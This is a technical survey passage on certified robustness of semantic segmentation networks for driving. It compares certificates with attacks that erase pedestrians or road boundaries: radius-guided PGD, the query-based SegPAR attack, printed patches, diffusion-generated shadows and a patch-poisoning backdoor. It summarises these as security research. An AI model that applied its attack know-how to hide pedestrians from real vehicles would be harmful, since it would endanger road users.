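The pixel radii in a certificate also indicate where a network is weakest. Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, use this information to improve attacks. They add slight noise to the image, average the network's output over eight noisy copies, and compute a radius for each pixel with the formula from randomized smoothing. Each pixel's loss then gets the weight

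$$w = \frac{1}{1+\exp(2r-4)},$$

where $r$ is its radius, so fragile pixels count for more.

The radii are certified for a smoothed copy of the network, not for the network under attack, and serve only to rank the pixels. With the paper's default noise of $\sigma = 0.001$, typical radii would be a few thousandths and the weights would be almost equal, so the radius was presumably measured on another scale in the experiments, such as multiples of $\sigma$. On that scale, a pixel with $r = 0.5$ would have a weight of 0.95, and one with $r = 3$ would have a weight of 0.12.

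At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, adding the weights to PGD lowered pixel accuracy under attack from 39.7% to 30.9% on PASCAL VOC and from 58.1% to 50.7% on Cityscapes. The average relative gain over all settings was 13.9%, and the weights increased the attack time from 3.6 to 4.0 seconds per image.

Qu and colleagues favour fragile pixels, while TsallisPGD begins with confident ones, yet both improve on PGD. This may be because both methods stop focusing on pixels that are already confidently misclassified. The radius formula uses the probability of the most likely class, even when that class is wrong, so these pixels have a large radius and a low weight.

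For partial erasure, favouring the fragile pixels makes sense because the attacker can leave the others alone. Complete erasure requires changing the most resistant pixels too, and giving them almost no weight could make the attack fail. The advantage also disappears if the attacker chooses the new class. In a targeted test at an ℓ2 budget of 10, the radius-guided attack moved 95.3% of the pixels to the target class, while an existing targeted attack moved 96.5%. Qu and colleagues explain that a pixel with a small radius changes easily to some class, but not necessarily to the one the attacker wants. The margin and the gap in the Lipschitz bound differ in the same way.

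An attack on SegCertify, the smoothing method, with an ℓ2 budget of 10 reduced pixel accuracy to 21.9% on PASCAL VOC and 26.3% on Cityscapes. A smoothed model can therefore fail badly well outside its certified radius. This does not refute any certificate, since the radii published for SegCertify on Cityscapes are mostly below 1.

### The gap on a certified network

Massena and colleagues compared their certificate with attacks on the same Lipschitz network. They attacked 500 Oxford-IIIT Pet images with ALMA, ASMA and PDPGD, and kept the most damaging result for each image. For ALMA, they cite the 2021 image-classifier attack on which ALMA prox is based. The 2021 attack suits an ℓ2 test, because ALMA prox minimises the ℓ∞ norm.

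One curve shows the networks' pixel accuracy under strong attacks, and another shows the accuracy that the certificate guarantees. The true worst-case accuracy lies between them. The networks withstood the attacks well, and the gap between the curves widened as the perturbation budget grew.

Massena and colleagues give three reasons for the widening. First, the Lipschitz bound is tight at small budgets, but larger budgets require a more robust and less accurate network. Second, output perturbations become less feasible as the budget grows. Third, the attacks may miss stronger perturbations, which would make the measured accuracy too optimistic.

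The first reason needs some caution because both curves equal the clean accuracy at a budget of zero, so even a crude certificate would look tight close to that point. How quickly the curves separate would be a more informative measure. The third reason could matter a great deal, since later attacks have often overturned earlier results. Minimum-norm attacks are also poorly suited to this plot. Knowing that such an attack needs a norm of 2 to ruin 99% of an image reveals little about how many pixels an attacker could change with a norm of 0.5. A fixed-budget ℓ2 attack with one of the newer losses would be a natural addition.

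The test measures accuracy over all pixels. Massena and colleagues report no corresponding attack for the polyp and "person" certificates, and their result on pets does not carry over to them. The gap between the bound and what an attack achieves could be much wider for a small object, because the certificate lets the attacker concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels' logits, which may be impossible in practice.

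The missing comparison could use the existing certificate. For each polyp or pedestrian, the sorted pixel radii already give $B$, a lower bound on the erasure radius. An ℓ2 attack restricted to that object's pixels, with any replacement class allowed, would give an upper bound. If the two bounds were nearly equal, they would determine the radius almost exactly. If the upper bound were 10 times $B$, it would be unclear whether the certificate is loose or the attack is weak, and further attacks could settle this only if one succeeded with a smaller perturbation.

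## What norm budgets say about realistic adversaries

The published certificates for people and polyps cover perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most a few tenths. How much protection they give depends on how an attacker can change the image. An attacker with access to the digital file can alter every pixel slightly, while one at the roadside can only put an object in front of the camera, which changes fewer pixels but by much more.

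### How small an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is

A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels holds 3,145,728 values. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 evenly over all of them changes each value by

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{3{,}145{,}728}}\times 255 \approx 0.014$$

grey levels. Spread over a pedestrian of 5,000 pixels, the same budget allows about 0.21 grey levels per value. Spent on a single value, it allows 25.5.

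Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, which rules out the first two options. If the original and the attacked image are both 8-bit files, the squared changes can total at most $25.5^2 \approx 650$, so the attacker could alter at most 650 of the three million values, by one grey level each.

The 2017 attacks that hid most pedestrians could change each of an image's 1,572,864 values by up to 10 grey levels. That allows an ℓ2 norm of up to $\sqrt{1{,}572{,}864}\times 10/255 \approx 49$, about 490 times the largest budget with a published "person" certificate. This compares only scale, because the networks differ and the attacks were not designed to keep the norm small. The strongest minimum-norm attack on Cityscapes needed a median of 0.24 grey levels to make nearly every pixel wrong. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, that corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.7.

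*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the general conversion rule. For $q > p$, an ℓp certificate of size $r$ on an image with $d$ values covers ℓq perturbations only up to $d^{1/q-1/p}\,r$. From ℓ2 to ℓ∞, the factor is $1/\sqrt d$, or about 1/1,774 here. The table shows how other changes to an image of this size compare with a budget of 0.1.

| Change to a 1,024 by 1,024 colour image | ℓ2 norm |
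|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| Rounding every value to a whole grey level | about 2.0 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level | about 7 |
| Every value changed by 10 grey levels | 70 |
| A patch over 1% of the image that moves each value by half its range | 89 |

Noise that no viewer would notice is thus about 70 times the size the certificate covers. The network may still handle such noise well, since random changes rarely point in a harmful direction, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

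### Attackers who see only the predicted mask

Most attacks that remove a class need the network's weights and control over every pixel. Bär and colleagues describe one way an attacker might gain that control on the road. Cars may one day exchange sensor data with each other and with servers, and an attacker could send a manipulated image through that channel. The weights are harder to get, so it matters how much an attacker can achieve without them.

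Song's SegPAR attack requires only submitting images and seeing the predicted masks. It first records which pixels the network assigns to each class. A small learning agent then picks pixels inside each region and sets their colour channels to 0 or 255. It keeps the changes that work best and adds more, using at most 1,000 queries per image. The table gives the mean IoU on 100 Cityscapes images.

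| Network | No attack | SegPAR | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | 79.8% | 10.1% | 3.3% |
| PSPNet | 79.3% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| SegFormer | 80.2% | 34.1% | 4.0% |
| SETR | 78.0% | 48.1% | 3.9% |
| PSPNet with DDC-AT | 71.4% | 40.5% | 4.2% |

The two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, hold up better than the two ordinary convolutional networks. So does the network defended with DDC-AT, even though strong gradient attacks have broken that defence with small dense perturbations. The DDC-AT network may resist sparse changes, or 1,000 queries may be too few to find the damaging ones.

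Song also plots each class's IoU for DeepLabV3. Traffic signs, traffic lights, persons and riders lose most of their IoU within about 200 queries. The plot does not separate lost pixels from false detections.

The final version of SegPAR is nevertheless close to a class-erasure attack. For each class $c$, it rewards the agent for the number of pixels in $S_c$ that newly lose their original class, minus the number that return to it. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the size of $S_c$ times the increase in the erased share $e_c$. The attack averages the reward over all classes, but an attacker who kept only the term for "person" would be searching directly for perturbations that erase that class. The class plot comes from a simpler version, which rewards any change of class, even a change back to the correct one.

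These changes are far outside the certified ℓ2 budgets. Changing a single pixel from mid-grey to black already gives a norm of 0.87. In a full Cityscapes frame, 3.3% of the pixels is about 70,000 pixels, and if their values move by half their range, the norm is about 230. That is several times the norm of the 2017 attacks, although SegPAR leaves more than 96% of the pixels untouched. Song points out that defective sensor pixels cause similar errors without any attacker.

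The number of queries limits where such an attack would work. Bär and colleagues ran ICNet at about 19 full-size frames per second on a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, 1,000 queries take 53 seconds, and by then the scene in front of a moving car has changed. The attack is a more realistic threat to stored images, such as scans waiting for analysis.

### Printed patches

An attacker without access to the image file can still put something in front of the camera. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that a perturbation computed for one photograph stops working when the angle or the light changes. Attackers therefore print a conspicuous pattern that they have optimised over many random changes in size, rotation, perspective and brightness. This optimisation method is called expectation over transformation.

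In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested adversarial patches on driving networks. Digital perturbations had previously erased pedestrians from the output of one of these architectures, ICNet. They tuned patches to particular scenes in a driving simulator, then printed one on a billboard and tested it outdoors. They found the attacks "notably less effective in the real world" and questioned their practical relevance for driving. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) contrasts this result with those for image classifiers and object detectors, which patches fool more easily.

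The distance between the patch and the object matters for class erasure. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to more types of patch and found that the damage often stays close to the patch. A billboard would then be unlikely to erase a pedestrian across the road, although a pattern on the pedestrian's own clothes might. The same group has since begun to measure this more systematically in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues), which covers both natural and deliberate disturbances that affect only part of an image.

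Distance from a patch may protect transformers less, because attention lets any part of the image influence any other. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) shows a small patch that changes a Swin transformer's predictions over a large part of an image. The 2025 transferability study also found that the effects of patches stay local in convolutional networks but not in transformers. In both cases, a patch optimised for one model had little effect on the others, so an attacker would need the target model or a good copy of it.

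Printed patches have hidden pedestrians from object detectors. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a patch printed on A4 paper while a phone recorded from inside a car approaching from 20 metres at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person with more than 90% confidence when the paper was blank, but failed completely when it carried the patch.

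The patch may have worked better than the billboard because it was on the target, or because it attacked a detector, which gives each object only a few scores, whereas a segmentation network classifies each of the object's pixels separately. The tests do not show how much each difference mattered. A patch on a pedestrian's chest may well erase that pedestrian from a segmentation too.

A few successful recordings are also weak evidence that a patch works throughout an approach. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes to reconstruct a real scene digitally, place one fixed patch in it, and vary the viewpoint and lighting in a controlled way. For class erasure, such a test could show whether a pedestrian disappears from the segmentation long enough to matter or only in occasional frames.

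### Shadows and wet roads

Some changes to a scene would not look like an attack. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, searched for shadows and wet surfaces that make a driving system miss the edge of the road. They tested MapTR, which turns images from six cameras into a map of lines. MapTR doesn't label pixels, but the failure resembles class erasure because a whole type of object disappears from the output.

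The MIRAGE method encodes real camera images in the internal representation of an image generator trained on driving scenes, then searches for a nearby representation that makes MapTR miss the road boundaries. A map of the real road layout constrains the generator so that it doesn't move the boundary itself. A second constraint steers the changes towards descriptions such as "a wet road surface".

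On 100 scenes, MIRAGE reduced the average number of detected boundaries by 57.7%, from 8.14 to 3.44. An ordinary pixel attack reduced it by 72.0%, and a pair of roadside patches reduced it by 19.2%. The results differ more when the defender cleans the images first. Median filtering, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours, restored 80.7% of the detections the pixel attack had suppressed but only 35.7% of those MIRAGE had suppressed.

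MIRAGE finds dangerous conditions, but someone would still have to create them on the road. Wang and colleagues don't require a shadow in one camera's image to match the view from the next camera, so some of the changes may be impossible in three dimensions. In a small trial on a closed road, they copied the main shapes of their patterns in chalk, and even this crude copy made road elements disappear or appear as intended. The result supports the idea that the weakness also exists on real roads, but the trial was a proof of concept and didn't measure a success rate.

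A pixel-norm certificate is of little use against realistic adversaries. For boundary removal, the published image quality score is 30.5 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 7.6 grey levels per value and an ℓ2 norm of about 30 for one camera image of 424 by 800 pixels. A person would see the same road in different weather, but a small block of garish colours could have the same norm, so the norm doesn't distinguish between the two perturbations.

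These certificates don't cover backdoors either, though for a different reason. An attacker who poisons the training data, as in *Poisoning the Pixels*, can teach the network itself to relabel an object as background whenever a printed trigger appears.

### Certifying against a patch

Demasked Smoothing, a defence by Yatsura and colleagues, certifies segmentation models against patches by limiting the patch's area instead of its norm. It assumes one rectangular patch of at most a given size. The attacker may place it anywhere and print anything on it.

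The defence hides parts of the image in several ways, fills the hidden parts with an inpainting model and segments each result. It works with any segmentation network and needs no retraining. Its two versions give different guarantees.

The first version, called recovery, keeps the correct class in the output despite the patch. It divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked copies, each showing every fifth column. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five copies give the same class at a pixel, at least three still give that class after any attack, so the majority vote stays the same. In general, if a patch can affect $T$ copies, this guarantee requires at least $2T+1$ copies.

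The second version, called detection, leaves the original output unchanged and adds a warning at each pixel where the prediction from any masked copy differs from the original. Each masked copy now hides only one broad column, and the columns overlap so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. For an image 1,024 pixels wide and a patch 102 pixels wide, nine columns of up to 204 pixels are enough.

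This works because one copy of the attacked image hides the patch, which makes it identical to the corresponding copy of the clean image. If a pixel passes the check on the clean image, the model gives it the original class in that copy. If the pixel also passes on the attacked image, the prediction there agrees with the copy and is therefore also the original class. An attack can therefore change the pixel's predicted class only by triggering a warning.

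The table shows results for BEiT-B, a transformer, on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. Recall is the share of a class's true pixels that the model labels correctly. Large classes, such as road, building and sky, cover more than 20% of the pixels, on average, in images where they appear.

| | Detection, patch of 1% | Recovery, patch of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mean IoU | 53.1% | 24.9% |
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.6% | 46.2% |
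| Clean recall, large classes | 70.9% | 60.8% |
| Certified recall, large classes | 57.3% | 41.3% |
| Clean recall, all classes | 64.5% | 29.8% |
| Certified recall, all classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| Correct pixels with a false warning | 20.0% | none |

Certified recall matters for erasure because one minus its value is an upper limit on the false negative rate. Under recovery, no permitted patch can push the false negative rate, averaged over all classes, above 87%. Under detection, averaged over classes, at least 32.6% of a class's true pixels either keep their correct class or trigger a warning. Because these figures are averages, some classes may have no protection.

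A patch can cover a small object, but recovery can also erase one with no attacker present. Each pixel is visible in only one of the five copies, and an inpainting model fills in the hidden columns. It can extend a stretch of road from the neighbouring columns, but those columns contain no trace of a pedestrian who stood entirely inside a hidden one. The other copies then outvote the one that shows the pedestrian. This probably explains why clean recall falls by more than half over all classes but only by about ten percentage points for the large ones.

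Detection keeps the pedestrian in the output, but a copy that hides the pedestrian will disagree with the original prediction, which causes a false warning and prevents certification. The proof still gives some protection against a patch placed elsewhere. If a copy hides the patch but leaves the pedestrian visible, and the network labels the pedestrian correctly in that copy, then the attacked output either keeps the label "person" or triggers a warning, even if the pedestrian's pixels had no certificate on the clean image. The hidden columns run from top to bottom, so this protection fails for a patch directly above or below the pedestrian if every column that hides the patch also hides the pedestrian. The published recall figures do not include this protection because they count only pixels that are safe against a patch in any position.

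A car would benefit only if it treated the warnings as possible obstacles, and it would get many of them in ordinary traffic. Certification is also slow. On five data-centre graphics cards, the 2,000 validation images took 1.2 hours for recovery and two hours for detection, or about two and four seconds per image. The guarantee does not cover several scattered patches or a patch larger than the assumed size.

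### Does certified robustness amount to security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certification does not yet improve security, and may even reduce it by making people feel safer than they are. Most of their examples concern image classifiers, but their arguments can be tested on class erasure.

Their central objection is that a certificate does not show whether the image had already been attacked. If an attacker has altered an image so that the network labels a pedestrian as road, the network may still certify that label, since a stable prediction need not be correct. Researchers avoid this problem by testing on images they know are clean, but a deployed system may receive images that have already been attacked.

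The objection is correct, but it has less force if the attacker really does stay within the budget. The distance from the clean image to the attacked one is the same in both directions, so a Lipschitz certificate can be applied to the image that arrives. Suppose that $L = 1$ and that the winning class leads "person" by at least 0.03 at every pixel where the network does not predict a person. Each of these pixels could have been "person" in the clean image only if the perturbation used at least $0.03/\sqrt2 \approx 0.021$ of its budget there. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attacker could have removed at most

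$$\left\lfloor\frac{0.1^2}{0.021^2}\right\rfloor = 22$$

person pixels. A nearby pedestrian cannot have disappeared in this way. The calculation is the one that bounds false positives in the class IoU certificate, applied to the received image. A certificate for the pixels that are still labelled "person" cannot replace it, since a fully erased pedestrian has no such pixels left.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing where a model is weak, and they recommend restricting access to the radii. The sorted pixel radii do show which parts of a pedestrian are easiest to erase, and attacks guided by such radii have done somewhat more damage than plain gradient attacks. But an attacker who has the weights can compute the radii anyway, so secrecy helps mainly against someone who can only query the system. Even an attacker who knows the radii cannot succeed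 below the certified budget.

Another objection is that norm budgets can exclude realistic attacks such as rotating or shifting an image, which are easy and hard to notice but can produce a large ℓp norm. If neighbouring values in a 1,024 by 1,024 image typically differ by five grey levels, shifting the image sideways by one pixel changes it by about 35 in ℓ2 norm. Cullen and colleagues add that many certificates are too small to rule out even imperceptible perturbations measured in the certificate's own norm. Both points apply to the "person" certificates, whose largest budget, 0.1, is smaller than the rounding error of an 8-bit image.

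The possibility of new attacks is a good argument for certification. Yatsura and colleagues argue that an attacker can use a new method before anyone has built a defence against it. A worst-case bound such as that of Massena and colleagues covers every change within the budget, whatever method produced it, including accidental changes.

The history of attacks on segmentation supports this reply, because defences that survived one attack have often failed against the next. But at current budgets, the guarantee has little practical value against class erasure. It covers random noise on a 1,024 by 1,024 image only up to a standard deviation of about 0.014 grey levels, and it doesn't cover SegPAR's changes, printed patches or shadows. The same argument is stronger for patch certificates, because a real attacker might be limited to the size of a poster.

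Cullen and colleagues accept that even a limited certificate improves security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to mislead users, who may then neglect other precautions. Stating the budget in grey levels, next to the class it protects, would remove much of this risk, because few buyers would think that a certificate covering changes of 0.014 grey levels per value also protects against a poster.

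### From one frame to a whole vehicle

A certificate covers one image from one camera, but driving decisions depend on many images. Suppose we know a lower bound $B_t$ on the erasure radius for each frame $t$, and the attacker can use a budget of $\varepsilon$ on every frame. If the car's software keeps a detected pedestrian in memory for several frames, the attacker has to erase the pedestrian from all of them, which is impossible if $\varepsilon$ is below the largest $B_t$ in that period. If a single missed frame can cause harm, $\varepsilon$ must be below the smallest $B_t$ to guarantee safety. With bounds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the first system is safe for $\varepsilon$ below 0.3, and the second only for $\varepsilon$ below 0.1.

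Pedestrians take up more of the image as the car approaches, and their certified radius usually grows too. The frames with the largest certified radius may therefore come too late for the car to brake. Using information from earlier frames helps less against a physical patch, because the patch stays in view and can affect every frame in the same way.

Other sensors may detect what the camera network misses. Bär and colleagues describe research vehicles that combine cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A change to the camera image does not remove a pedestrian from the lidar data, so the car may still detect the person when the camera network's "person" class has been erased. How much this helps depends on how the car resolves disagreements between sensors. A certificate for the camera network does not cover that process or attacks on the other sensors.

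Researchers have only recently paid much attention to how attacks affect the planner, which chooses the car's path. According to the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), most attacks until then had targeted a single component, and nobody had studied whether the errors spread to later stages. The tests with MIRAGE included a simple planner that chose a path using MapTR's output. A path counted as off-road if it crossed a boundary that MapTR had detected on the clean images.

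| Attack | Boundaries suppressed | Off-road paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | 72.0% | 55% |
| MIRAGE | 57.7% | 52% |
| Roadside patches | 19.2% | 39% |

The patches suppressed about a quarter as many boundaries as the pixel attack but caused more than two thirds as many off-road paths. In a separate test where the patches barely affected the map, only 3% of the paths left the road, so the planner rarely makes this error by itself. The damage to the path is evidently not proportional to the share of objects lost. Whether a certified limit of 20% on partial erasure is tolerable therefore depends on which parts disappear and what the planner does without them.

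The consequences also vary widely between scenes. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four tested driving models on one recorded drive. Averaged over many drives, patches lowered the performance of one of these models by at most 3.3%. Digital attacks did substantial damage to the same model, so its resistance to patches did not reflect general robustness.
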